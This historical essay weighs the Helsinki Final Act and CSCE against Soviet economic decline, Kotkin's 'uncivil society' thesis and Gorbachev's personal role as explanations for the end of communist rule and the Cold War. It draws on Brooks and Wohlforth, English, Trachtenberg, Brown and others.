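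That year the Stasi also began to hold back. Walter Süß, again in Peter and Wentker, studied how it reacted to the Vienna meeting's final document, under which everyone was free to leave any country, including their own. In February 1989 the general in charge of criminal investigations told his staff that a state's influence abroad depended on how well it kept its political agreements. In March a paper from his department concluded that the usual practice of arresting people, sentencing them to prison and selling them to West Germany was now restricted and in some cases no longer possible. In the first eight months of 1989 the Stasi handled 145 investigations of emigration-related offenses, 84 percent fewer than in the same months of 1988. After a killing at the Berlin Wall caused an outcry abroad, Honecker also stopped border guards from shooting at civilians who tried to escape.

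This is close to what Thomas's argument predicts, since officials limited repression to protect their state's standing. Süß gives the Vienna document only part of the credit, alongside growing dependence on West Germany and the change in Soviet policy. Soviet delegates had resisted the strongest human-rights clauses until 1988, when reformers gained ground in Moscow, so the document was largely a product of Soviet reform and not a fully independent cause. Some loosening also came before the document. Trips to the West by East Germans below retirement age rose from 66,000 in 1985 to 1.2 million in 1988.

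### Five oppositions and five endings

East Germany was unusual because its citizens had another German state to move to. Elsewhere in the bloc, the size of the opposition and the way communist rule ended varied enormously between countries.

| Country | Size of the opposition | How communist rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Solidarity: almost 10 million members in 1981 | Talks with Solidarity, then partly free elections in June 1989 |
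| Hungary | 34 intellectuals signed a letter supporting Charter 77 in 1977; new parties formed only in the late 1980s | Party reformers negotiated free elections |
| Czechoslovakia | Charter 77: about 240 first signatories, fewer than 2,000 by 1989 | Mass protests in November 1989, after which dissidents took office |
| East Germany | About 160 groups known to the Stasi in 1989, besides the exit applicants | Mass flight and protests in autumn 1989 |
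| Romania | About 200 people signed the writer Paul Goma's human-rights appeal in 1977; no lasting organization | Violent uprising in December 1989 |

Poland had by far the largest opposition and was the first to vote its rulers down. But Solidarity began with strikes in the shipyards and drew on the Catholic Church and earlier workers' protests. The Helsinki Final Act is unlikely to explain why ten million people joined. The CSCE may have helped Solidarity indirectly. Selvage thinks Soviet leaders avoided sending troops into Poland in 1980–81 for the same reasons they made concessions at the CSCE meeting in Madrid: they hoped to influence West European opinion and needed West European trade. Martial law was a heavy defeat for Solidarity, but a Soviet invasion would probably have been worse, and enough of the union survived underground that the government needed its cooperation in 1989.

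Charter 77 was much closer to Helsinki in its origins and language, but it was tiny in a country of 15 million people. It had little to do with whether communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia and a good deal to do with who replaced it. It did not try to bring down the government, and could not have done so. The crowds came out in November 1989, a week after the Berlin Wall opened. The Charter provided a group of people whom the crowds would accept as negotiators and whom the police had failed to discredit. Havel was president by the end of December.

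In Hungary, most of the initiative came from reformers inside the ruling party, who allowed new parties, negotiated with them and opened the border with Austria. The evidence for a human-rights explanation is weakest here, unless CSCE norms influenced the reformers themselves.

Romania had signed everything the others had, but when it accepted the Vienna document in January 1989, it announced that it would ignore the humanitarian parts. East Germany was hardly more sincere. It told Gorbachev that it would not carry out the clause on Helsinki monitoring groups, though in practice it tolerated such groups. Süß explains that East Germany was not in a position to be as self-absorbed as Romania. Money probably mattered too. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, had spent the 1980s paying off his country's foreign debt, which caused its people terrible hardship, and by 1989 Western lenders had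 little hold over him. The comparison favors Selvage's linkage over the norms alone, because the two governments had signed the same text but differed in how much they needed the West. However, this is only one pair of countries, and they differed in many other ways, including whether their citizens could watch West German television.

### Kotkin's "uncivil society"

Small oppositions faced very different governments, yet all the governments fell within months of each other, so the oppositions may not explain the collapse. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues this in *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution by Jan Gross. In a passage that appears in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), Kotkin describes civil society as "more a consequence than a primary cause of 1989". In his account, independent organizations became possible once the party had given up its monopoly of power and the state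 its monopoly of the economy. He makes an exception for Poland and a partial one for Hungary, where reform communists had to build up the opposition to have somebody to negotiate with. In the other countries, he regards the focus on the opposition as fiction. He argues that the society that mattered was the "uncivil" one of party bosses, censors, secret policemen and generals, because the collapse happened there.

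Kotkin explained the mechanism in an interview with Princeton University. Communist governments justified themselves as superior to capitalism, and by the 1980s they plainly were not. From about 1970 some of them borrowed Western money to buy technology, planning to repay it by exporting better goods. The goods did not sell, so they took new loans to pay off old ones, and their officials knew that they depended on the capitalists. In the 1940s fewer than a thousand Romanian communists had been sure that history was on their side, but their successors, who ran a huge state, no longer believed it. When Gorbachev withdrew the Soviet guarantee in December 1988, some crowds were enough to start what Kotkin calls a political bank run, in which people rush to abandon an institution because they see others doing so.

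Two of Kotkin's observations count against the human-rights explanation. The dissidents of 1989 had been just as brave in 1979 and 1985, when no regime collapsed, so their courage cannot explain the timing. Outside Poland, the size of the protests also had little to do with the size of the opposition organizations. Enormous crowds gathered in East Germany and Romania, which had the most feared secret police and hardly any organized opposition.

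The British historian Timothy Garton Ash dismisses the idea that the CSCE transformed Eastern Europe as a "Helsinki myth", as Peter and Wentker recall in their introduction, but he disagrees with Kotkin about the opposition. He attributes the revolutions to economic and social conditions inside the communist countries and especially to the courage of opponents there, and ranks Western policy second or third. This explanation fits Poland well. It fits East Germany only if the opposition includes people outside organized groups, such as the exit applicants, who had no leaders and few meetings but whom the Stasi prosecuted more harshly in the 1980s than it did the civil-rights activists. Kotkin is right that organized civil society outside Poland was small, but that does not mean citizens had put no pressure on their governments before the crowds appeared.

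The Stasi's plans suggest another reply. It had arrest lists with 13,000 names, knew who led the 160 or so groups, and could probably have broken them up in the summer of 1989. Süß says that, for political reasons, the party leadership never gave the order. Kotkin would call this demoralization, and by October that is probably the right word. In the spring, however, Stasi officers were writing memos about what other governments would find out and how they would react. They sound more like people weighing the consequences of an arrest than people who had lost faith in socialism. Part of what Kotkin describes as a loss of nerve may have been the effect of the CSCE and of Western credit. If so, his account and Selvage's overlap, because debt is central to both.

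### China and Albania

Kotkin himself tests the argument against China. In June 1989 about a million people demonstrated in Beijing, the leadership sent in the army, and the Communist Party is still in power. China had never signed the Final Act, and its government had been deeply suspicious of the CSCE and accused Moscow of acting in bad faith there.

Communist rule survived in China, which had made no Helsinki promises, but this is weak evidence that such promises mattered elsewhere, because China differed from Eastern Europe in almost every other way that might matter. Its communists had won power in their own civil war and did not rely on a foreign army, so they had no Soviet protection for Gorbachev to withdraw. Their economy had been growing fast for a decade. China also poses a problem for linkage, because its leaders used force in 1989 even though they badly wanted Western trade and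 investment. This suggests that economic need restrains a government only if its leaders think they cannot withstand the reaction.

Albania comes closer to a European case without Helsinki, since it was the only communist state in Europe that refused to take part. Mëhill Kaba, whose research in the Albanian archives Pap summarizes, finds that Albanian leaders objected to the conference on ideological grounds and recognized that stability at home required isolation. Chinese pressure was not the main reason. Albania's 1976 constitution also banned foreign loans, so Western governments had no Helsinki signature or debt to use as leverage. Communist rule still ended there. The party permitted rivals in December 1990, won the first contested election the following spring and lost power in 1992.

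So a communist government could fall without having taken part in the CSCE, but we can learn little from Albania about what would have happened to the others without it. By the time Albanian students and workers protested, every communist government in the Warsaw Pact outside the Soviet Union had already fallen, and any contribution the CSCE made to those events affected Albania indirectly. The Albanian government had also begun seeking admission to the CSCE in 1990. Albania differed from the others in having earlier chosen to stay out, and leaders who avoid an agreement for fear of its effects at home are likely to be better than others at preventing such effects by other means. A clean comparison would need an indebted Soviet ally that had stayed outside the CSCE, and there was none.

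## How much does Soviet economic decline explain?

East European governments that needed Western credit had to consider how their lenders would react before they jailed their critics. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, two American political scientists, think economic need had a similar effect in Moscow. By the late 1990s, dozens of scholars had credited the end of the Cold War to ideas, above all to Gorbachev's "new thinking", which included the beliefs that the two sides could be secure only together and that some values are common to all humanity. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Brooks and Wohlforth object that these scholars had not worked out how much choice the Soviet economy left to anyone in Gorbachev's position. They argue that slowing growth, the cost of the army and the allies, and isolation from a changing world economy made retrenchment the most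 likely choice. They address the change in Soviet foreign policy in the late 1980s and explicitly exclude the break-up of the Soviet Union.

### Growth, empire and isolation

The Soviet economy grew fast from the 1920s to the 1960s, except during the war years, and then more and more slowly. Brooks and Wohlforth see a sharp turn for the worse in the mid-1970s, after which growth rates halved in five years. Soviet products were often of such poor quality that they soon needed replacing, so an economy growing at 3 percent a year may really have been stagnant. The Soviet Union also became the first industrialized country where life expectancy fell and infant mortality rose in peacetime.

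Soviet military and foreign commitments were expensive. In the early 1980s, defense took roughly 40 percent of the state budget and 15–20 percent of GDP, at least four times the American share. The CIA estimated that the cost of the country's global position had more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. The Soviet Union also sent oil and raw materials to Eastern Europe in exchange for goods that would have sold badly anywhere else. In 1984, party leader Konstantin Chernenko publicly told its allies to meet their economic responsibilities.

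Other great powers have declined without abandoning a rivalry. Brooks and Wohlforth think Soviet leaders had fewer options because they measured themselves against a single rival, which had always been much richer and was allied with most of the other leading economies. When Britain declined before 1914, it could hope that the states overtaking it would check one another.

Economic decline explains the cuts better than it explains why the Soviet Union opened up to the West. Russian governments had traditionally responded to a technological lag by turning inward, squeezing consumers and putting more money into catching up. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that turning inward had become far too expensive by the 1980s because Western companies had begun to share the rising cost of research and spread production across many countries. One study they cite found an average of 6.5 new alliances a year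 among information technology and biotechnology firms in the early 1970s, and 271 a year in 1984–87. Nearly all the alliances joined firms in North America, Western Europe and Japan. They were most common in industries that also supply armies, such as electronics, computers and aerospace, so isolation worried Soviet generals as well as reformers. The Soviet Union was far behind in computers, making 51,000 personal computers in 1987 while the United States made more than 8.6 million.

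Gorbachev first tried to revive the economy from within the bloc, by moving technology from military to civilian industry and linking Soviet factories with those of Comecon, but by 1987 it was clear that neither would work. That year his government legalized foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it allowed foreigners to own a majority of a joint venture. But Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and officials in Moscow understood that the restrictions would stay until Soviet foreign policy became less threatening. Retrenchment would therefore save money and might also give access to Western firms. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American secretary of state that his country could not stay isolated and had therefore accepted "such a lopsided deal" on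 intermediate-range missiles. If Selvage is right, the need for Western trade had already influenced Soviet diplomats at the Madrid meeting.

### What a one-point gap does

In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, according to CIA figures. This sounds like a small difference. Suppose, however, that the Soviet economy starts at 57 percent of the size of the American one, and that it grows by 2 percent a year while the American economy grows by 3 percent. After twenty years the Soviet economy has grown by 49 percent and the American economy by 81 percent, so the Soviet share is

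57 × (1.02 ÷ 1.03)²⁰ ≈ 47 percent.

This is a serious loss for a country in an arms race. At the start, the Soviet Union has to spend 1.75 percent of its output to match each 1 percent of American output spent on weapons. Twenty years later it has to spend 2.1 percent, and it has hardly any prospect of reversing the trend by working harder at the same things.

Brooks and Wohlforth compare the Soviet case with Britain, whose economy grew by 56 percent between 1893 and 1913 while Germany's grew by 90 percent. They give the average gap as 0.8 points a year, though the two totals imply about one point. British leaders were alarmed enough to cut their commitments and seek better relations with rivals, including Germany. The comparison shows that a gap of this size can change a great power's policy, but that the change need not end a rivalry, since Britain and Germany were at war by 1914.

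The 57 percent figure is a CIA estimate for 1970, when the Soviet economy supposedly came closest in size to the American one. Many economists, including some at the CIA, think it is much too high. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that the agency had made the Soviet economy look about three times as large as it was. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, thinks the CIA's estimates were probably too high but finds little evidence that they were that far off. The date of the peak is also uncertain. In 1984 the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy was 58 percent as large as the American one in 1975 and 55 percent as large by the early 1980s, which would put the peak at least five years later.

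Most of this uncertainty does little to weaken the economic explanation. The CIA's estimates, the official Soviet data and the more pessimistic figures of the Russian economist Grigory Khanin all show growth slowing after 1960. If the economy was smaller than the CIA believed, the same army was an even heavier burden. The relative output of the two alliances is harder to reconcile with the economic explanation. By CIA estimates, the United States and its allies together produced about three times as much as the Warsaw Treaty countries in 1960, and the ratio was about the same in 1970 and 1980. By this measure, the Soviet position was no worse in 1980 than it had been when Nikita Khrushchev was promising to overtake the Americans, but Soviet leaders could now expect it to worsen rather than improve.

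### Ideas as a product of decline

A supposed cause is "endogenous" if it is largely the product of another cause in the explanation. Suppose a firm that has lost money for years hires a consultant, who advises it to close a factory. The advice comes before the closure, and the directors quote it when they make the decision. But they hired a consultant and listened to the advice because of the losses. Without this consultant, they would probably have found another or closed the factory anyway.

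Brooks and Wohlforth think that new thinking played roughly the consultant's part. Nobody doubts that Gorbachev's advisers held new ideas or that policy changed after they gained influence. But the ideas may have had little effect of their own if decline discredited the old policy and made almost any cheaper alternative attractive. Testing this requires checking whether policy changed when the economy worsened or when the ideas arrived, and what officials who disliked the ideas thought should be done.

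### Why the cuts came in 1988

Gorbachev knew about the economic problem before he took office. In December 1984 he said that only faster growth would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. Yet when he took office, he first increased military spending.

The Soviet defense burden had fluctuated by then. CIA analysts quoted by Trachtenberg estimated in 1970 that it was about 15 percent of output during the Korean War and about 9 percent through most of the 1960s. The estimates for the early 1980s are far higher, at 15–20 percent, though revised methods probably account for part of the difference. Brezhnev and his two successors held down the growth of military spending, and in 1982 Brezhnev summoned his commanders to lecture them on the subject. The burden still rose in the early and mid-1980s, which can happen despite such restraint when the rest of the economy slows or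 weapons become more expensive. Gorbachev then dropped the restraint and included an increase in military spending in the 1986–90 five-year plan. He also escalated the war in Afghanistan in the hope of ending it, and agreed to send more arms to allies in the Third World.

Brooks and Wohlforth explain this as a bet on "acceleration", Gorbachev's first economic program, which relied on the defense industries to raise productivity and was supposed to pay for everything else. By 1988 the program had plainly failed. That December, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut half a million troops, and he asked for nothing in return. When the Politburo discussed whether to publish the real size of the defense burden, he refused, saying that people would then find the cuts absurdly small.

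| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output (%) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
| Budget deficit (% of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Internal debt (% of GDP) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 | no figure |
| Hard-currency balance of payments ($ billion) | 0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 | −11.8 (first half) | no figure |

The figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected from several sources only partly support their account. Public finances deteriorated badly in 1988, when internal debt jumped from 22 to 36 percent of GDP. But output grew slightly faster that year than in 1987, and the foreign balance improved. Output collapsed in 1990, after Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts and the East European governments had fallen. The collapse therefore cannot explain the decisions of 1988, though it may help explain why he accepted a united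 Germany in NATO.

Gorbachev was also partly responsible for the deficits. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves say that his acceleration policy produced a budget deficit, suppressed inflation and a foreign-exchange shortage on top of the older decline. A more cautious leader might have faced slow stagnation in 1988 rather than a fiscal crisis. So the economic pressure said to explain Gorbachev's choices was partly a result of his earlier ones, and the charge of endogeneity applies to the economic explanation as well.

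Robert English, a historian of the new thinkers, believes that Gorbachev intended radical retrenchment all along. If so, the delay reflects the time he needed to get around his opponents. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that memoirs can establish what he secretly wanted. They point to notes of Politburo meetings from 1985–87, which show him looking for a more favorable form of the Cold War without risking traditional Soviet interests. The planned increase in military spending supports their reading, since it would have been an expensive way to hide a plan to disarm. But a leader can move gradually toward a goal he only half admits to, and the order of events would look much the same.

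### What the old thinkers wanted

Many Soviet officials never accepted Gorbachev's "new thinking." If decline looked so serious because of his ideas, these "old thinkers" should have worried less about it and wanted a different policy. Brooks and Wohlforth searched memoirs and interviews for such a policy and did not find one.

Some of their witnesses are hard to dismiss. Akhromeev hanged himself after the August 1991 coup failed, and wrote in a note that everything he had worked for had been destroyed. Before the Soviet collapse, he and a fellow traditionalist had written that the country could not afford to continue the military confrontation after 1985. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister who joined the coup, told an interviewer in 1999 that the Soviet Union had "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO countries. The head of the Military-Industrial Commission said at a meeting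 on strategic arms that his country needed a treaty like bread and water and could accept a two-to-one disadvantage, or worse.

Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defense industry, did resist. He told Gorbachev that the military took less than 12 percent of output, while Gorbachev put the figure at 20 percent. Baklanov later conceded that it might have been 15 percent. His argument persuaded few colleagues. Even Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative in the Politburo, recalled that a military budget of 18 percent of national income was stifling the economy.

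English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults this analysis for favoring material causes over others, particularly the influence of the new thinkers. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, quote many of his objections to answer them. English accepts that the Soviet Union was badly overextended and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with conservatives, but he denies that most of them agreed with Gorbachev. He thinks they delayed arms control where they could and gave way because of careerism and Gorbachev's tactical skill. Yazov's agreement proves little because he owed his post to Gorbachev. After 1991, such men also had reason to hide any plans they had made against the policy.

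The reply on Yazov is fairly convincing. English relies on a biography by a fellow officer, which describes Yazov as enthusiastic about Gorbachev early on and aware of what the arms race cost. As minister, Yazov commissioned a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century, and he most admired the large troop cuts after the Crimean War. The claim about hidden plans is weaker still. By 1999 many Russians regretted the loss of the Soviet Union, so a retired marshal could only have gained by showing that he had proposed something better.

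English's most specific evidence is an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the general staff. Gareev recalled that he and his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had wanted to drop costly clients in the Third World, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. English treats this as an alternative to retrenchment. But Brooks and Wohlforth point out that in the same interview Gareev also spoke of shrinking the army, reducing the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe and ceasing to build aircraft carriers. This would have been a larger retrenchment than anything Gorbachev achieved before 1988. Gareev wanted the savings for a crash program in military electronics, on the scale of the effort that had produced Soviet thermonuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. By Gorbachev's account, 20 of the 25 billion rubles the state spent on science already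 went to the military, so there was little left to divert.

Brooks and Wohlforth win this exchange on their own definition of retrenchment, but that definition is very broad. Under Gareev's plan, the Soviet Union would have had a smaller, better-equipped army and fewer expensive allies. It might have been no less hostile to the West, and it could still have used its remaining troops to keep allied governments in power. The old thinkers' evidence shows that officials of very different outlooks wanted to cut costs, but not that they would have given up Eastern Europe. Most of them never had to say whether they would, because Gorbachev made the hard choices and they could complain about the details.

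The exchange narrowed the disagreement. English had read Brooks and Wohlforth as saying that decline made retrenchment unavoidable. They replied that they had meant only that it was the most probable response, and conceded that they should have been clearer. They didn't estimate how probable it was, and complained that English hadn't either. More importantly, they accepted that their argument about endogeneity concerned how new thinking became policy, not where it came from. Some new thinkers had developed their views over decades, through foreign contacts and moral conviction. Economic decline may explain why they won the argument in the Politburo in 1988, but it leaves open why they argued for common security rather than a smaller, more technologically advanced army.

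### How early did Soviet leaders know?

The economic explanation must allow for a delay between decline and policy change, because leaders need several bad years to recognize a trend and will try easy remedies first. Brooks and Wohlforth date the serious decline to the mid-1970s and its recognition to the late 1970s or early 1980s, which makes the delay fairly short. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks both dates are too late.

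He shows that the slowdown was common knowledge among Western specialists by the mid-1960s. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, from 6 to 10 percent a year in the 1950s, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to tell the NATO allies. Bad harvests accounted for much of the fall, and growth partly recovered, but economists such as Abram Bergson at Harvard concluded that the problem was built into the system. The Soviet Union had grown mainly by adding workers and machines. When the labor force grows slowly, the stock of machines has to grow faster than output to keep output growing at the same rate. Investment then takes an ever larger share of what the country produces, leaving a shrinking share for consumers and soldiers. The only lasting remedy is to get more out of each worker and machine.

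The Soviet economy was failing to do this. Trachtenberg reproduces estimates by William Easterly and Stanley Fischer that productivity in this sense grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, 0.8 percent in the 1960s and 0.1 percent in the 1970s, then fell slightly in the 1980s. CIA analysts noticed that the defense burden had been highest while the economy was growing fastest, and concluded by 1970 that military spending was not the main cause of the slowdown. If they were right, cutting military spending could relieve the budget but could not end the slowdown.

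Soviet leaders had much the same analysis. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, admitted in a 1965 speech that productivity growth was slowing and that the management system no longer suited modern conditions. In 1968 the Academy of Sciences prepared a report for him on the economy's problems. After Brezhnev lectured the Central Committee about them in December 1972, a senior figure from industry remarked aloud that the speeches got nicer while things got worse, and nobody in the crowd turned around.

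If Soviet leaders had known about the economic decline for twenty years, it is harder to believe that it forced them to act in 1988. The historian Mark Kramer made a version of this objection before Brooks and Wohlforth published their article. He found much worry about Soviet relative power in Politburo transcripts from 1980 onward, but thought that none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered his liberalizing reforms. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Kramer also doubts that fully open archives could settle whether power or ideology mattered more.

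Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, suggests instead that the economic explanation is right but that its supporters apply it to too short a period, because decline was already making Soviet policy more cautious under Brezhnev. His best evidence is the Politburo meeting of 10 December 1981, when Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took control of Poland. He mentioned the heavy economic and political sanctions the West would impose, and said the Soviet leadership had to think of its own country first. Other leaders also ruled out troops, and none replied that losing Poland would change the decision.

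This striking evidence suggests that Gorbachev's refusal to use force had a precedent. But three days later the Polish government imposed martial law, so Soviet leaders never had to stand by while a communist government fell. Kramer calls Andropov's remark an anomaly. The same leadership had invaded Afghanistan two years earlier, when the economic problem was already familiar. Trachtenberg is probably right that decline limited what Brezhnev's generation was willing to do in Poland. Extending the argument back to the 1960s weakens it, however, because a pressure that lasted more than twenty years under very different policies cannot explain much about why one of those policies replaced another.

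### What decline leaves open

Economic decline explains little about when the Cold War ended. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, a reply to Kramer, Wohlforth (2000) accepts that theories based on power cannot determine timing, and adds that rival theories are no better. Soviet output was still growing in 1988, and a government willing to accept stagnation could probably have carried on for some years. Gorbachev became leader in 1985 because his three elderly predecessors had died within two and a half years. If Andropov had been healthier, a different leader would have faced the same economic pressure.

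Economic decline is somewhat more helpful in explaining why Soviet troops stayed in their barracks in 1989. Wohlforth divides the possible responses to decline into lashing out, holding fast, and appeasing the stronger side while retrenching. Lashing out made no sense against a richer, nuclear-armed rival. Using force to hold Eastern Europe would have united the West, cut off credit and left Moscow paying for bankrupt allies. One of them, East Germany, needed new Western loans to survive by November 1989. Nuclear weapons also made retreat safer, since no Western army was likely to exploit it. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, goes further and argues that any explanation must center on the nuclear revolution.

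Still, these are only reasons for reluctance, and governments often do expensive things to avoid humiliation. Soviet leaders also did not plan to lose their allies when they retrenched. Brooks and Wohlforth believe that the Soviet leadership, including Gorbachev, would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens had not organized against their governments. But Soviet leaders were no longer willing to make large sacrifices to keep it. Soviet economic statistics cannot explain why those citizens organized or why most of them did so peacefully.

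Political liberalization is the hardest change to explain by economic decline. Cutting troops saves money, but releasing dissidents, relaxing censorship and holding contested elections save very little. In the 1960s American economists expected the Soviet Union to face a choice between stagnation and some kind of market, and neither required free speech. Trachtenberg notes that China's experience shows things could have turned out very differently. An economic reformer might even have wanted tighter political control while prices rose and factories closed. The political scientist Archie Brown gives much more weight to Gorbachev's own convictions, which could account for much of the liberalization that decline leaves unexplained. Wohlforth himself writes that Moscow had choices and that another leader might have chosen differently.

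## How much depended on Gorbachev, and did Helsinki influence him?

Archie Brown argues that Gorbachev was personally important, partly by comparing him with the other men who could have led the Soviet Union in 1985. If Brown is right, the CSCE could have helped to end the Cold War just by influencing Gorbachev and his advisers.

### The men who might have led instead

In *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Brown (2021) considers the nine other full members of the Politburo when Chernenko died in March 1985. Based on their biographies, memoirs, interviews and recorded remarks, he is sure that none of them would have chosen democratization or declared that every country could choose its own political system. They unanimously recommended Gorbachev to succeed Chernenko, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the minutes, and Gorbachev recalls that they all thought things could not stay as they were. Brown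 gives this agreement little weight because getting the country moving again was too general a goal to force a hard choice on anyone.

In October 1987 Heydar Aliyev, one of the nine, objected at a Politburo meeting to the word "pluralism" in a draft of a Gorbachev speech, calling it an ideological term from the West. Anatoly Lukyanov, a Central Committee secretary, added that the party would not share power with anyone. Gorbachev removed Aliyev from the Politburo that year. In March 1988 Yegor Ligachev, an early ally of Gorbachev, used the party apparatus to promote a neo-Stalinist newspaper article. Gorbachev responded by making his plans more radical, and that summer he got a party conference to approve contested elections for a new legislature with real powers.

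A smaller episode, described in Zagorski's *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE* (2006), also supports Brown. Zagorski draws partly on a journal he kept at the time. In early April 1989 the Politburo discussed a new version of the criminal code that dropped the articles prosecutors had used against dissidents. Then, while Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were in London, most of the Politburo signed a text with an additional article against "defaming the state", and Gorbachev had to accept it when he returned. Most of the 1985 members had gone by then, so even a Politburo that Gorbachev had largely reshaped was more repressive without him.

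However, someone applying Brown's method to Gorbachev's record in March 1985 would probably have concluded that he would not democratize either. Brown himself describes Gorbachev as a communist reformer who became a social democrat in the second half of the 1980s. The rivals' later behavior is better evidence than their earlier careers. Several of them watched the same events as Gorbachev for years, but there is little sign that they changed their minds as he did.

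In 2007 Brown disagreed with Brooks and Wohlforth, arguing that the Cold War ended when it did because of new leadership and new ideas, combined with the power of the general secretary's office. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had overstated their claim, which was only that political leaders agreed on shrinking the army and cutting the cost of the empire. They considered this uncontroversial and thought the real dispute was whether the military agreed. They also denied relying on standard realist theory, which explains foreign policy mainly by the balance of power.

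This reply, like their answer to English, narrows their claim to cost-cutting, which Aliyev could have supported while hating pluralism. Another general secretary would probably have cut costs too, perhaps later and by less, so Gorbachev seems least necessary to Soviet retrenchment and most necessary to the restraint of 1989. That January Vadim Medvedev, a close ally, warned Gorbachev that a crisis was coming, and Gorbachev answered that the East Europeans would have to decide for themselves how to live. Mark Kramer writes in *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that in the spring the Politburo secretly decided, at Gorbachev's urging, not to intervene in Eastern Europe whatever happened to the governments there. It did not tell those governments. Keeping up a threat of force costs little money as long as nobody tests it, so a leader who only wanted savings had no need to renounce force in public,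 as Gorbachev did at the United Nations.

### Zubok's "accident"

The historian Vladislav Zubok also thinks Gorbachev was exceptional, but is much less impressed by the results. In his introduction to a roundtable on Morgan's book, reposted in Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), he calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history". He argues that the Soviet Union lost its allies and then its republics so quickly because Gorbachev's strategy failed and his reforms were badly designed. In his view, Gorbachev should have prepared the population for the shock of a more open world, but his policies made the shock worse.

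Brown disagrees about the last stage. He thinks the Soviet breakup was unintended and avoidable, and he blames Yeltsin most, for declaring Russian law superior to Soviet law in 1990. But he accepts that Gorbachev's tolerance and new foreign policy made the breakup possible. The two historians therefore disagree far more about Gorbachev's skill than about his importance.

"Accident" is a slightly misleading word for Gorbachev's selection, since his colleagues chose him deliberately, though without knowing what kind of leader he would be. If Zubok is right, any influence Helsinki had through Gorbachev still depended on the luck of his selection. The three leaders before him had ignored most of the Final Act's human-rights provisions for almost ten years.

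### From Geneva to the general secretary

Gorbachev had no part in negotiating the Final Act. He was running the party in Stavropol, in southern Russia, and moved to Moscow only in 1978. Historians have suggested several ways the Act's ideas could have reached him.

One way Helsinki could have influenced Gorbachev is through reform-minded officials, above all Anatoly Kovalev, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva. Morgan finds that Kovalev saw the negotiations as a way to reform the Soviet Union and make socialism more humane. In *Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act* (1995), Kovalev calls the agreement's Soviet supporters "renovationists" who helped to bring the concept of human rights to their country, though he had an obvious interest in seeing his work that way. He was still a senior diplomat under Gorbachev, but that did not guarantee him influence. According to Chernyaev's *Notes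 from the Politburo Session* (1986), Gorbachev told colleagues in September 1986 that Kovalev's draft of a letter to Reagan was "no good at all" and that he had replaced it with something more dramatic. Some supporters of the Final Act also did not want its freedoms soon. Andropov had favored it but thought the Soviet state and society would not be ready for such openness for at least another decade.

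Helsinki could also have influenced Gorbachev through the Soviet constitution of 1977, which reproduced the Final Act's ten principles word for word as rules for relations with other states. Reformers could therefore quote them as Soviet law. But the same constitution guaranteed the Communist Party's leading role, and the KGB broke up the Helsinki groups while it was in force. The principles had little effect unless the Soviet leader already wanted to quote them.

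Morgan also thinks the CSCE was echoed in Gorbachev's slogan of a "common European home", a continent whose two halves would share values and security. The two ideas are similar, but that does not show where Gorbachev got his. Zubok points out that Brezhnev and the Soviet elite already thought of themselves as Europeans and saw a return to the European concert of nations as natural. Gorbachev also had practical uses for the idea. In 1990 he argued against quick German unification on Western terms by proposing a pan-European approach, which he said was closer to the spirit of the CSCE. Gottfried Niedhart, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that Western ideas converted Gorbachev at all and suspects that the state of the Soviet economy mattered more.

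Western demands at CSCE meetings left much better records, especially where they concerned things that Gorbachev then did. Morgan lists several such acts, including releasing political prisoners, ending radio jamming and easing travel, and also mentions Gorbachev's order that the army comply with the CSCE's military rules. If the Final Act was a motive for these acts, it should appear in papers officials wrote before he decided on them. Gorbachev may instead have had other reasons and cited Helsinki to overcome opponents. Or he may have connected the acts to Helsinki only afterwards, when describing them. In June 1991, for example, he said on accepting the Nobel Peace Prize that the ideas of the Final Act were turning into real policies.

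### Political prisoners

In September 1986 Gorbachev wanted a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. At a meeting on 22 September, Shevardnadze reported that the Americans first required Moscow to settle the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the KGB had arrested, and to respond positively to a list of dissidents headed by Sakharov. Gorbachev agreed to release Daniloff at once and Orlov in a month. He would also answer a separate request about 25 people, but wanted to decide for himself whom to free and when. In Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev worries about losing face and never mentions Helsinki, although Orlov had been sent to the camps for leading the Moscow Helsinki Group.

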